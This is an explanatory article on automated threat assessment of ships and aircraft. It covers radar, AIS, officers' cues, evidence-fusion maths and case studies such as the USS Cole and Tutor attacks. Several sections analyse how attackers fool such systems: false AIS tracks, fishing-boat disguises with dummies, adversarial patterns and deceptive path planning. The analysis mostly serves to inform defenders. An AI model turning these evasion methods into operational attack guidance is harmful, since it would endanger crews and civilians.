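# Deceptive movement against automated threat assessment of vessels and aircraft

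## How automated systems judge whether a vessel or aircraft is a threat

Automated threat assessment uses software to estimate, from sensor data and context, how likely a vessel or aircraft is to do harm, and how soon. Warships, ports and air defences use it because there is more traffic than people can watch. More than 60,000 ships pass through Singapore each year, and Tan (2007), in *Tactical Plan Generation Software for Maritime Interdiction Using Conceptual Blending Theory*, judged it nearly impossible for a few patrol craft to investigate each of them closely. An adversary who knows that software sorts the traffic has a reason to deceive it through movement, appearance or choice of companions, so that it rates the adversary's craft as harmless.

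Missed threats and false alarms have both killed people. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an Iraqi aircraft as a threat before its missiles struck. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had taken for a military aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher write in *Air Threat Assessment* (2002) that such incidents made decision aids a priority for the US Navy, which then had little documented knowledge of how its own officers judged threats. Deception is meant to make a system miss a real threat, but a system tuned only to avoid such misses will tend to mistake harmless craft for threats.

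### From sensor report to threat score

Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, describes how a warship's crew and software handle a possible threat. A sensor detects an object, and software links successive reports of it into a track, the time-ordered record of its position, speed and course. Operators or software then classify the object (air or surface and, if air, missile or aircraft) and identify it as friend or otherwise, though a person usually does the identification. The next steps are threat evaluation, which ranks the objects by danger, and weapon selection. Officers can do the ranking by hand, leave it to the machine or combine the two. Hammond notes that a human in the loop may catch a wrong decision but may also add too much delay.

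Errors at each step carry over to the next. If the tracking software merges two boats into a single track, the later steps assess a vessel that does not exist, and no scoring method can correct the error.

To rank threats, Hammond asks whether an object can do damage (capability), whether it is or soon will be close enough to the defended asset to do so (proximity), and whether it means to (intent). The defended asset is the ship, berth or site that the system protects. Sensors provide much of the information needed to judge capability and proximity, but they can't measure intent. Software has to infer intent from behaviour, replies to challenges and the political situation, and Hammond concedes that the result is largely subjective.

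*A Category Based Threat Evaluation Model Using Platform Kinematics Data* (Çöçelli and Arkın, 2017) defines threat evaluation as a function f: T × A → [0, 1], where T is the set of observed objects, A is the set of friendly assets, and the output runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). The function takes one object and one asset at a time and has no term for what a second object is doing, which causes much of the difficulty in assessing groups.

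### What radar, cameras and AIS measure

Radar calculates an object's range from the time its pulse takes to echo back, and its bearing from the direction of the echo. Successive echoes give speed and course. Radar measures range and angle accurately but gives no information about identity, according to *An EW Perception of Requirements for Sensor and Weapons Integration*, a paper on electronic warfare. The same paper describes receivers that pick up the other side's radar transmissions, often before that radar can detect the ship carrying the receiver, and classify them by type. The type of radar usually reveals the type of platform. These receivers detect nothing when the object keeps its radar off.

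A camera records a vessel's appearance, including the shape of its hull, its size, its markings and what is on deck. A single camera measures bearing well but range poorly, and darkness, fog and spray degrade its images.

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) relies on ships to report their own identity, type, position, course and speed by radio. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite receiver, while the crew or installer enters the name, type and destination. A crew can enter a false type or switch the transmitter off, and many small boats don't carry one. Radar can contradict a false position, but it is much less useful against a false claim to be a fishing vessel. To check that claim, the defender needs a camera, a boarding party or a judgement about how fishing vessels move.

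Aircraft also identify themselves by radio. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a transponder on the aircraft answers a radio challenge. Unlike civil versions, military versions encrypt the answer, which makes it much harder to fake.

### The cues that naval officers use

A cue is an observable feature that serves as evidence of threat. Liebhaber and Feher summarise interviews and experiments with US Navy personnel who averaged three and a half years at sea in air defence roles. The studies found 18 cues, though an officer typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Tan reproduces Liebhaber and Feher's list of 15 cues for surface vessels. The grouping in the table is added here for orientation.

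| | Aircraft | Surface vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Position and movement | speed, altitude, course, range, closest point of approach, manoeuvres, nearness to an air lane, flight over land or water, position relative to weapon range | speed, heading, distance, closest point of approach, recent manoeuvres, sea lane, position relative to weapon range |
| Signals and declarations | IFF reply, radar emissions | radar emissions, voice communication, destination |
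| Load | weapons carried | cargo |
| Company | coordinated activity, number of aircraft in the formation | coordinated activity, number of vessels |
| Context | origin, intelligence report, visibility, friendly support nearby | regional intelligence, friendly support nearby |

Coordinated activity and the number of craft were thus on both lists more than twenty years ago. Liebhaber and Feher define coordinated activity as a track that communicates with another track or is near one. Officers knew that this mattered, but it was not among the six cues that carried most weight for aircraft, which were, in order, origin, IFF reply, intelligence report, altitude, nearness to an air lane and radar emissions. Experienced people put more trust in what an object is than in how it moves. For surface vessels, Çöçelli and Arkın report from the same line of research that platform type, weapon range, radar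 emissions and flag ranked above range, heading and speed.

The officers first guessed the type of aircraft and then compared it with a template for that type, rather than adding up evidence item by item. The template consisted of a set of relevant cues, a range of expected values for each, and a baseline threat level. The better the aircraft fitted the template, the lower they rated the threat. Liebhaber and Feher found no sign that anyone switched templates because of conflicting data. In about 36% of the cases where a value did not fit, the officers supplied an explanation that reconciled it with the template.

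They built an algorithm on this pattern. It checks the six heavy cues first and moves on to the others only if one of the six is out of range. Its ratings correlated with those of 17 experienced officers at r = 0.708 (p = 0.022). On a standard test, those figures imply about ten rated cases, so the evidence of agreement is limited. The correlation also doesn't show whether the ratings were correct. The order of the checks matters for deception because if the six heavy cues all look normal for an airliner, the algorithm stops before it checks manoeuvres, speed or coordinated activity.

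### Closest point of approach and closing rate

Nearly every system computes two of the movement cues, the closest point of approach (CPA) and the closing rate. The CPA is the point at which an object will be nearest to the defended asset if both hold their present course and speed. The closing rate is the speed at which the distance between them shrinks.

Let **r** be the object's position relative to the asset and **v** its velocity relative to the asset. Then

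time to CPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

distance at CPA = |**r** + **v** × (time to CPA)|

closing rate = −(**r** · **v**) / |**r**|

Hammond gives an example in arbitrary units. The asset is stationary at (3, 5), and the object is at (2, 3) with velocity **v** = (5, 3). The object's position relative to the asset is **r** = (−1, −2), so **r** · **v** = −11. The object reaches its closest point after 11/34 ≈ 0.32 seconds, at a distance of 1.20 units. Its speed is 5.83 units per second, but its initial closing rate is only 11/√5 ≈ 4.92 because it is not heading straight at the asset. The closing rate falls to zero at the closest point and then turns negative.

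All of this holds only while the object keeps a straight course. Hammond's report adds time before hit, the time the object would take to reach the asset if it flew to the closest point and then turned hard towards the asset. In the example this is about 0.53 seconds, but an object that turned towards the asset at once would need only √5/5.83 ≈ 0.38 seconds. Time before hit is therefore not a lower bound on the warning a defender will have, and a designer who treats it as one will overstate the margin.

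### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and models of normal traffic

A perimeter alarm is the simplest way to turn cues into a warning. The designer draws a line around the asset, and the alarm sounds when a track crosses it, perhaps only if the closing rate is positive. The rule is easy to audit and always gives the same answer for the same input. Hammond objects that a chain of yes-or-no questions suits uncertain sensor data badly, because a small measurement error near a boundary can flip the answer. The rule is also weak against a deliberate opponent, who can work out what it ignores after learning how it works.

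Graded scores make the boundary between threat and non-threat less sharp. Çöçelli and Arkın designed a model for small naval platforms that lack the equipment to identify what they see. Using only position, speed and course, it scores several cues, applies Bayesian inference to mark some objects as threats, and ranks objects by a weighted rating. Aircraft and surface vessels have separate weights. For vessels, the model also considers changes in speed, giving more weight to slowing down than to speeding up. Çöçelli and Arkın note that speed cannot establish what an object is, because a fast craft can travel slowly. They adjusted the weights after watching trial runs and evaluated the model on synthetic scenarios, so its performance against real traffic, let alone an opponent, is still unknown.

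An intent classifier is a model trained on labelled tracks to assign a new track a purpose, such as transit, following or attack. It doesn't use hand-written weights, and it can pick up combinations of cues that no officer wrote down. But recorded attacks are rare, so the attack examples usually come from a simulator, and the classifier learns what the simulator's programmers thought an attack looks like.

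A model of normal traffic needs no examples of attacks. It learns from recorded tracks where each type of vessel goes, how fast it travels, and where it turns, and it flags any track that would be improbable in that traffic. The sea-lane and air-lane cues and the officers' templates are hand-made versions of the same idea. Because the model detects unusual movement rather than hostile intent, it also flags harmless cases such as a trawler with a failing engine, which are one source of the false alarms that burden these systems. It does not flag an attacker who keeps to the usual pattern.

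Real systems can combine these designs, for instance with a fixed perimeter behind a classifier. Designers of such systems then have to decide what happens when their parts give conflicting results.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

Bayesian networks, which link variables by conditional probabilities, are one standard method. In Hammond's illustration, an object is capable of attack with probability 0.9. It has hostile intent with probability 0.7 if capable and 0.2 if not. The probability that it is a threat is 1 if it has both capability and intent, 0.1 if it has only capability, and 0.2 if it has only intent. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding the results gives a threat probability of 0.63 + 0.027 + 0.004 = 0.661. The calculation is sound, but it requires a number for every entry, even those nobody knows anything about. A value of 0.5 for "hostile" could therefore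 mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence.

Evidential reasoning, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, keeps the two apart. A source distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of possibilities, and it may leave some on the whole set, "hostile or benign", which here means "unknown". Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying every belief of one with every belief of the other. Where the two beliefs are compatible, the product goes to what they have in common. Where they contradict each other, it goes into a conflict term K, and the rule then divides everything else by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again:

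m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B, C with B ∩ C = A] / (1 − K)

Suppose source 1 is a radar track on a closing course, which supports "hostile" with weight 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unknown. Source 2 is an AIS message from a declared fishing vessel, which supports "benign" with weight 0.5 and leaves 0.5 unknown.

| | Source 2: benign 0.5 | Source 2: unknown 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1: hostile 0.6 | conflict 0.30 | hostile 0.30 |
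| Source 1: unknown 0.4 | benign 0.20 | unknown 0.20 |

K is 0.3. Dividing the other three products by 0.7 gives hostile 0.43, benign 0.29 and unknown 0.29. An operator who sees only these figures cannot tell that the sources disagreed, because a single vague sensor could have produced the same ones. Yet the disagreement may be the most informative thing in the data. It can come from a faulty sensor, a mixed-up track, or an object whose declared identity does not fit its behaviour. A deceiver who controls one source but not the other produces this last kind of disagreement.

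Stronger disagreement makes the loss worse. If source 1 gives hostile 0.9 and source 2 gives benign 0.9, each with 0.1 unknown, the conflict K is 0.81. After the division, the result is hostile 0.47, benign 0.47 and unknown only 0.05, even though the sources contradict each other. A variant by Ronald Yager adds the conflict to "unknown" instead of dividing. It gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82 here, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 in the fishing-vessel case. This better reflects how little is known but is less helpful to someone who must act. A designer can avoid choosing between the two methods by storing K with the combined result and showing it to the operator.

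### A trial on simulated aircraft

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) use evidential reasoning to identify the aircraft ahead of a pilot and judge whether it is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. They found no public data, so they simulated 500 trajectories for each of eight types of target, from airliners and helicopters to fighters and missiles. Each trajectory lasts 20 seconds, and the system updates its assessment after each one-second segment.

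In a simulation study by Bhutia and colleagues, three classifiers first estimate an aircraft's type from its speed, acceleration, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. Individually, they were 81%, 76% and 74% accurate. The system uses each classifier's error rate as the weight it gives to "unknown", so even the most accurate one always gives "unknown" 19%. Some types are hard to tell apart, especially bombers and airliners, which had the same ranges of speed and turn rate in the simulation. For these, the system can answer "bomber or airliner". When the classifiers conflict over the two, it assigns the conflicting weight to the pair instead of discarding it and rescaling the rest, as Dempster's ordinary rule does. Accuracy rose to 88%, compared with 85% for Dempster's rule, and the number of misjudged stretches of bomber flight fell from 475 to 251. Part of that gain may come from the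 scoring, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct when the pair contained the true type.

A decision tree, a model that works through a sequence of tests, estimates intent. Its inputs are the target's estimated type, sorted into three threat levels, and the share of each second in which three geometric conditions held: the distance was shrinking, the target was pointing at the pilot's own aircraft, and a target behind it was flying broadly the same way. The tree alone reached 93% accuracy. Combining its outputs over time with Dempster's rule lowered accuracy to 85%. The rule treats each second as independent evidence, so an early belief grows stronger and is hard to correct when the target changes its behaviour. The three engineers therefore measure how far each new result lies from the accumulated belief, and they discard the history and start again when that distance exceeds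 a set limit. This brought accuracy back to 93%, the same as the tree alone, though they report that correct predictions came with higher confidence.

The simulated stretches were labelled "attacking" or "non-attacking" using the same three geometric conditions that the tree receives as input. The 93% therefore measures how well the system recovers a definition, and it also reflects errors in identifying the type. It does not show whether the definition captures intent, since the answer key also labels a hostile aircraft "non-attacking" if it does not yet meet the conditions. The rules also make the verdict milder when the type is uncertain. A non-attacking bomber is "suspicious", but a non-attacking target identified only as "bomber or airliner" is "non-hostile", because that pair belongs to a lower threat level.

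Bhutia and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs. At the highest level of one kind of noise, accuracy at judging intent fell from 93% to 75%. This test measures tolerance of bad sensors, but an opponent does not choose errors at random. They state that the method assumes a single target and does not model cooperative or deceptive behaviour, and they leave settings with several targets to future work. Every engagement in their data has one target and one defender, so neither the training nor the test includes a pair of aircraft in which one holds the pilot's attention while the other closes in. Relational models, which researchers have built for attacks by groups of small boats, start from the case of several targets acting together.

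## What an adversary can change and what it cannot

Before testing a system against a deliberate opponent, and not just random noise, an evaluator needs a threat model, which is a written statement of what the adversary wants, what it can change and what it must give up to do so, what it can't change, and how much it knows about the system. Without one, a claim that a system "resists deception" means little, because nobody can tell which deceptions the tests included.

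The adversary wants to reach the defended asset, or come within weapon range of it, before the defender acts. It can change four things to do this.

| What the adversary shapes | What it affects | Cost to the adversary | Limit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported data: AIS, IFF replies, answers by radio | AIS receivers, databases that collect AIS, transponder interrogators | very low for AIS, high for encrypted military IFF | the craft's true position, which radar, cameras and satellites can measure |
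| Appearance | cameras and lookouts, radar only slightly | a local boat, paint, clothing, dummies | the size of the hull and the weight it must carry |
| Movement | every sensor that contributes to a track | time, fuel and longer exposure to view | top speed, turning ability, endurance and the need to get close |
| Company | the grouping of tracks, and the guards' attention | more craft, more people, more radio traffic | each companion is one more object to detect, and bystanders don't take orders |

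### False AIS tracks

In February 2021, nine Swedish Navy vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. AIS transmitters exchange much more than identity and position. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, by the data analyst Bjorn Bergman, describes how he and his colleagues found a pattern in this extra data that was distinctive to the false Swedish tracks. They then searched their worldwide database for the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021 and found matching track segments for nearly 100 naval vessels.

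The analysts confirmed false positions for 15 of these vessels, from seven countries, by comparing the tracks with satellite images taken at the same moment. Some were radar images, which can be taken through cloud and reliably show ships longer than 50 metres, and others were optical images, which show more detail in clear weather. The images never showed the ship at a position the pattern had marked as false. As a control, the analysts repeated the comparison for times when the same vessels were sending normal AIS, and each time they found a ship in the right place. A radar image of the North Sea showed two trawlers of 35 and 27 metres but not the 100-metre US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen, which AIS placed nearby. The false track took that ship into the Baltic on 23 September 2020, and four days later an apparently genuine signal placed it off Virginia, too far away to reach in that time.

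Many of the other suspect segments had no satellite image from the right time. The "nearly 100" are therefore segments that matched a pattern, and only 15 of them have been independently confirmed.

A more careful forger might evade the pattern search, which relied on a quirk in how someone had produced the tracks. The satellite comparison would be harder to evade because it relied on the absence of a ship at the reported position, which a forger cannot change. But the radar satellite passes over a given part of Europe only about every other day, far too seldom to warn a port. A port can make the same comparison continuously with its own radar, within the radar's range.

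The analysts could not establish who made the tracks or how the tracks entered the data. Shore stations had logged them, but satellites had not, and a station in Gdynia had logged one position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away and outside normal reception range. Organisers of simulated sailing races had earlier fed invented yachts into a public AIS website without affecting the radio signals that ships exchange. A threat model should therefore list false broadcasts and false database entries separately. A port that buys AIS data from a supplier is exposed to both, while a ship that uses only its own receiver is exposed only to false broadcasts.

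In all 15 confirmed cases, the false track showed a ship where there was none. Such tracks can waste a defender's attention or make an innocent ship look aggressive. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a live webcam showed it at the dock in Odessa. An attacker who wants to pass as harmless gains little from false coordinates because radar detects the boat. Lying about the vessel's name or type works better for that purpose.

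### Correct measurements and wrong conclusions

When an adversary moves a vessel or aircraft to mislead an observer, the sensors still work properly. Radar measures the craft's true course and speed, and a second radar confirms them. The mistake occurs when a person or program infers a purpose from the track, so more sensors of the same kind only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

In June 2025, US intelligence detected that Iran had loaded naval mines onto vessels in the Persian Gulf, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Iran readied to mine key Strait of Hormuz after Israel began strikes*. Nobody disputed the observation, but two US officials said Iran might have intended to close the strait, prepared in case an order came, or loaded the mines only to make Washington believe it would close the strait. Iran did not lay the mines in the strait. If this was deception,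 Iran was trying to look more dangerous than it intended to be, whereas a disguised attacker tries to look less dangerous. In both cases, an accurate sensor record is consistent with several intentions.

Physics still restricts what an adversary can stage. A craft that has to touch its target must cover the distance to it, and it can't do so faster than its top speed allows:

earliest arrival = distance / (top speed of the craft + speed of the asset)

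A boat with a top speed of 15 metres per second needs at least 200 seconds to reach a fixed berth 3,000 metres away, however it has behaved until then. Unlike the time before hit in Hammond's report, this is a true lower bound, because it assumes nothing about the boat's course. But the defender must know the top speed. If the software infers it from the apparent type of vessel, a disguise can make the bound wrong, since an ordinary hull may carry unusually powerful engines. A cautious designer therefore uses the highest speed that any craft of that size could reach. The bound is also of little use against a craft armed with a missile, which only needs to come within range.

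### Boats that passed as working craft

USS Cole, an American destroyer, was refuelling in the Yemeni port of Aden on 12 October 2000 when a small boat came alongside and exploded, killing 17 sailors. Paul Abney, a survivor interviewed in *Returning to USS Cole* (Collins, 2017), had photographed the boat before the blast, taking it for another of the garbage barges that seemed to be everywhere. Prosecutors later alleged that the two men aboard wore civilian clothes and made friendly gestures to the destroyer's crew, according to *Guantanamo Detainee Charged for Role in USS Cole Attack* (Miles, 2008), a report from the US Defense Department's press service.

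The boat's appearance, approach and setting all fitted the routine of a ship in port. James Parlier, the ship's senior enlisted sailor, told Collins that the crew would not have found the explosives even at a higher state of alert. Abney added that the rules of engagement barred the sailors from firing before they were attacked. A better threat score would therefore have helped only if it had led to a permitted action, such as keeping unsearched boats away from the hull.

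*Attack on USS Cole (DDG-67)* (Cox, 2020), the Navy's own history, reports that al-Qaida had tried the same attack on another destroyer, USS The Sullivans, in January 2000. That attempt failed because the attackers overloaded the boat with explosives and it stuck in the mud, and disguising the boat could not have reduced its weight. The history also reports that 27 US Navy ships had made short refuelling stops at Aden before Cole without being attacked. A model of normal traffic trained on those visits would have classified boats alongside a refuelling warship as harmless.

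In a more recent case, the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, hit the bulk carrier Tutor with an uncrewed boat in the Red Sea on 12 June 2024. The explosion flooded the ship and damaged its engine room, and one seafarer went missing, according to *Update on M/V Tutor and M/V Verbena* (2024), a release by CENTCOM, the US command for the region. Janes, the defence publisher, described the strike as the first successful attack by such a boat in the Houthi campaign against shipping that began in November 2023. The ship's master, Christian Domarique, told reporters that the crew had at first taken the boat for a fishing vessel with two people aboard. The people turned out to be dummies, according to his account in Lloyd's List's *Tutor master reveals horror of Houthi drone boat attack*. *Houthi's Blowfish*, an analysis on a website about naval craft, identifies the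 boat as a converted fishing skiff of a type common in the area.

The boat's movement did not fit its disguise. Domarique said that it was fast and manoeuvred before it chased the ship, and a 2026 study of disguised uncrewed boats examines this kind of mismatch. But recognising the mismatch may not be enough. Video described in TWZ's *First Look At Houthi Kamikaze Drone Boat That Struck Cargo Ship* shows three guards watching the boat approach for about 30 seconds without firing, though it does not show why. The security firm Ambrey, which TWZ quotes, considered the dummies significant because people use force less readily against a boat that seems to have a crew. Dummies can thus delay an already suspicious defender, because firing might kill someone.

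Leaving out the crew also has disadvantages for the attacker. In earlier Houthi attempts, according to Ambrey, operators steered the explosive boats by radio from a second skiff, which gave the defender another object to notice. Nobody had reported a second skiff near Tutor, and Ambrey thought the attackers might have controlled the boat from land. Savitz (2024) explains in *Uncrewed maritime vessels* that constant transmissions make a remotely controlled boat easier to track and capture, and that an opponent can disrupt the link. The boat could steer itself instead, but this is difficult on a crowded, rough sea. Savitz adds that investigators may be able to identify who sent a boat if they recover it or its wreckage.

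Some attackers don't disguise their approach. In March 2026, uncrewed boats apparently struck two tankers in the Gulf region, one of them anchored near an Iraqi port. Footage of the attack on the anchored tanker shows a speedboat-shaped object racing straight into the ship's side, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Sea drones target oil tankers in the Middle East*. A system built to detect disguised boats must also detect those that don't hide their purpose.

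### Disguised aircraft, marked drones and boats in groups

On 2 September 2025 a US military aircraft attacked a boat from Venezuela that the US government said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people. News' *US used civilian-looking aircraft in deadly drug boat strike, officials say* (2026) cites officials who told the *Washington Post* that the aircraft was crewed, had civilian-style paint and carried its weapons inside its body, out of sight. Salon's *The US used a disguised plane in the first drug boat strike* (2026) cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the aircraft's transponder was broadcasting its military number, but that the people in the boat probably had no equipment to receive it.

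The reported data were accurate and only the appearance was false, so the deception's success depended on the target's sensors. An air-defence unit with a transponder receiver could have noticed the contradiction at once, but a person looking up could not. A threat model must therefore cover the defender's sensors as well as the adversary, including which sensors work at night, in fog or beyond a certain range.

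The evidence for disguised drones is weaker. After attacks on three tankers in the Black Sea on 28 May 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Drone Attacks on Three Sanctioned Shadow Fleet Tankers in the Black Sea* (2026) repeated unconfirmed media reports that the drones aimed at two of them bore the word "police". Those drones apparently failed to explode, and no one claimed responsibility for the attacks. If the reports are right, the marking was meant for people or for cameras that read text, and it would not have affected radar.

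Company is the hardest of the four means to document, because a boat's companions may be accomplices, bystanders or both. In July 2026 six small boats approached a tanker south of Aden, and one came very close. MarineLink's *Tanker Approached by Multiple Small Boats Off Yemen* (2026) reports that the boats gave up the pursuit after the guards fired warning shots. Until then, the guards had to judge six tracks with a single rifle team. An adversary can exploit that with decoys and feints, but it has to find and coordinate the extra boats, and a group approaching together is one of the cues on the officers' lists.

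### What the adversary needs to know

Test results depend heavily on how much the tester lets the imagined adversary know. Five levels cover most cases:

- **None.** The adversary doesn't know how the system works, or even that the defender uses one.
- **Public knowledge.** It has read published guidance, research papers and manufacturers' descriptions, and knows which cues tend to count.
- **Feedback.** It can approach repeatedly and watch when the defender reacts, without seeing any scores.
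- **A substitute model.** It has built or bought a similar system, trained on similar traffic, and can rehearse against it.
- **Full access.** It has the model itself, including the alert threshold, and can calculate which change lowers the score most.

An adversary can learn much of what assessors look for from public sources. *Annex C*, published by UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that exchanges warnings with merchant ships, lists suspicious signs that include the closest point of approach, the number of people aboard relative to the size of the boat, equipment that has no use in fishing, AIS silence and a vessel that appears unmanned. The dummies on the boat that hit Tutor countered the last of these signs, though the Houthis could have thought of using them without reading the list.

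The most sophisticated adversaries reason about the assessor. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) considers attackers on computer networks who anticipate how an analyst will explain an incident and shape their visible behaviour to suggest the wrong explanation. Such attackers can more easily exploit an analyst who settles early on one explanation. Pareschi proposes keeping competing explanations open, along with the evidence that would decide between them, until one passes a threshold set according to the stakes. A network analyst can often wait for that evidence, but when a boat is approaching, each second of suspended judgement reduces the warning time.

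Some changes of appearance also require knowledge of the model. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a trained model misclassifies it. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*, Chen notes that such a pattern can enter a military system through its sensors if it is attached to the surface of an object. Chen then ran a wargame in which a reconnaissance aircraft looked for an airfield target, with and without such patterns. With them, the time to detect the target rose from 1 second to 358 seconds, and the attackers lost four aircraft instead of none. However, the wargame did not include an image recogniser. Chen represented the patterns by lowering the target's detectability, so the result assumes that they work and is not evidence that they do.

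Physical mimicry requires none of this knowledge. Anyone on the shore can see what local fishing boats look like and how they move. A useful assessment system, whatever its internal design, has to give those boats low scores to avoid constant false alarms, and a close enough imitation receives the same low score. Keeping the model secret makes it harder to compute an optimal evasion, but an adversary can still observe and copy the fishing boats.

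Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of harmless small boats in an area look like fishing skiffs, and the designer assumes that 12% of hostile ones do. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the object is hostile divided by its probability if the object is harmless, is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. If the odds that a boat is hostile were 1 to 100 before anyone saw it, the software lowers them to 1 to 500 when the boat looks like a fishing skiff. But if every attacker uses a fishing skiff, the true ratio is 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67, and the true odds are 1 to 60. The attackers have made the software understate the odds about eightfold just by choosing a common type of boat.

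### Ruses, perfidy and the danger to real civilians

The law of war permits many forms of deception, including ambushes, camouflage, decoys and false messages. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to believe that the law of war protects you, intending to betray that belief. Examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status. The difference between a permitted ruse and perfidy can be small. According to an analysis of the Cole prosecution on the legal website Just Security, the bombers' approach would not have been perfidious if they had crept up unseen at night in an unmarked boat, because they would have invited no one's confidence. Under the US Navy's legal handbook, a warship may fly a false flag and disguise itself as another kind of vessel, provided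 that it shows its true flag before it goes into action.

Feigning civilian status is therefore not enough for a conviction. The prosecution must also show that the attackers meant to gain and betray the crew's confidence. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whom Just Security cites, would also require proof that the crew held back because of that confidence and that their restraint made the killing possible. It is not obvious how Watts's test would apply if software lowered a boat's score and no sailor looked at it.

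The scope of the rule is also uncertain in conflicts between a state and an armed group, but the United States has charged perfidy in such a conflict. *Appellate Exhibit 287A (Al-Nashiri)* (2014), a filing in the Cole case, lists charges for both the Cole attack and the failed attempt on The Sullivans. The same question arose again over the aircraft of September 2025. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer, told the *Washington Post* that arming a civilian-looking aircraft for self-defence is lawful but that using its appearance to gain an enemy's confidence for an attack is not. He did not think the transponder signal settled the matter. The Pentagon replied that every aircraft is reviewed for compliance with the law of armed conflict, and the White House said that the operation had complied fully. Legal experts also dispute the administration's premise that it is in an armed conflict with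 drug cartels.

Evaluators should keep civilian disguise in the threat model, because even a warship that obeys the law on false flags may reveal itself only when it is already close, leaving little warning time.

The ban on feigning civilian status protects civilians. Defenders can spare fishing boats only while they can trust that a boat that looks like a fishing boat is one. Truthout's *Pentagon Conducted Lethal Boat Strike With Aircraft Disguised as Civilian Plane* argues for this reason that disguising warplanes makes future harm to civilians more likely. In the invented example above, a designer who learns that attackers use fishing skiffs has to raise the likelihood ratio for that appearance from 0.2 to 1.67, which raises the threat score of every real fishing skiff by the same factor.

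Disputes over mistakes of this kind are hard to settle afterwards. In May 2026 US Central Command said that its helicopters had destroyed Iranian small boats that were threatening commercial shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran says US strike in Strait of Hormuz killed 5 civilians* (Turan, 2026) reports an Iranian military source's claim that the Americans had hit two boats carrying cargo from Oman and killed five civilians. Neither side claimed that the boats were disguised, but they disagree about whether the boats were military or civilian, and disguise makes that harder to tell. A designer can reduce the risk to real fishing crews by giving appearance little weight as evidence for or against a threat and relying more on behaviour that an attacker can't avoid, above all the final approach to the asset.

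## How chosen movements mislead an observer who infers goals

A boat might head for a fishing quay and turn towards a warship only near the end. Computer scientists call this deceptive path planning, which means choosing a route that leads an observer to infer the wrong destination, or none. They treat it as the reverse of goal recognition, in which software tracks a moving object and assigns a probability to each of its possible destinations. An intent classifier that separates transit from attack makes a similar inference and can go wrong in the same way, although destination alone does not establish intent, since a pilot boat and an attacker may both be heading for the same ship.

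### Inferring a goal from the detour

A common method assumes that the mover travels efficiently. For each goal on the list, the software computes how much of a detour the mover would have made if it were going there:

excess cost = distance travelled + shortest distance remaining − shortest distance from the start

The software gives each goal a score of exp(−b × excess cost), where b sets how much a detour lowers the score, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get a probability. In the following example, two goals are equally far from the start, and the mover has travelled 4 units.

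| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance from the start | 10 | 10 |
| Distance travelled | 4 | 4 |
| Shortest distance remaining | 8 | 6 |
| Excess cost | 2 | 0 |
| exp(−excess cost), with b = 1 | 0.135 | 1 |
| Probability | 12% | 88% |

The mover may still be going to A, in which case it has traveled 2 extra units to make the observer 88% sure that it is going to B. With b = 0.1 the observer would give A 45%, and with b = 3 only about 0.25%. Raising b lets the observer identify the goals of honest traffic sooner, but also makes it more confident when a deceiver misleads it. The example treats A and B as equally likely at the outset. A designer with reason to think otherwise multiplies each value by the goal's prior probability before dividing.

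The distance travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels in the division. Each goal's probability therefore depends only on the mover's present position, regardless of its route. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, use this property to map each goal's probability at every location before anyone enters the area. A port could map its own approaches this way, and so could an attacker who knew the port's list of goals.

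### Showing a false goal or hiding the true one

Masters and Sardina take a distinction from older theories of deception. A mover can show a false goal by making it look more probable than the true one, or hide the true goal by keeping the observer undecided. They measure the first by the false goal's lead in probability over the true one, which is 0.76 in the example. They measure the second by entropy, the amount of uncertainty in the probabilities, which is 0.53 bits in the example and would be 1 bit for an even split between two goals. An observer who believes in a false goal sends the guards to the wrong place, while an undecided one has to guess and may guess right.

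As an example of hiding a goal, Masters and Sardina cite an experiment by Philip Root and colleagues in which drones scouted a route for ground forces while the other side watched. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender could not tell from their flights which one the forces meant to use. Hiding the route this way requires flying over all the other roads as well.

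Masters and Sardina call a step on a path deceptive if, at that step, the observer does not rate the true goal as more likely than every other goal. Every path to a goal has a last deceptive point, after which the true goal remains the most likely until the mover arrives. The distance from that point to the asset is all the warning that this kind of goal recognition can give. Masters and Sardina measure it by the length of the shortest remaining route, rather than by the time or number of steps spent deceiving, because a mover can circle for hours without getting closer.

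The experiments tested several strategies on 50 problems set on maps from video games, with three false goals added to each. The table compares three of the strategies up to the distance at which the observer can no longer be wrong about the goal.

| Route | Average length | True goal not yet ahead, halfway to that distance | True goal not yet ahead, just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% of paths | 12% of paths |
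| By way of a false goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Shortest path that is deceptive throughout | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

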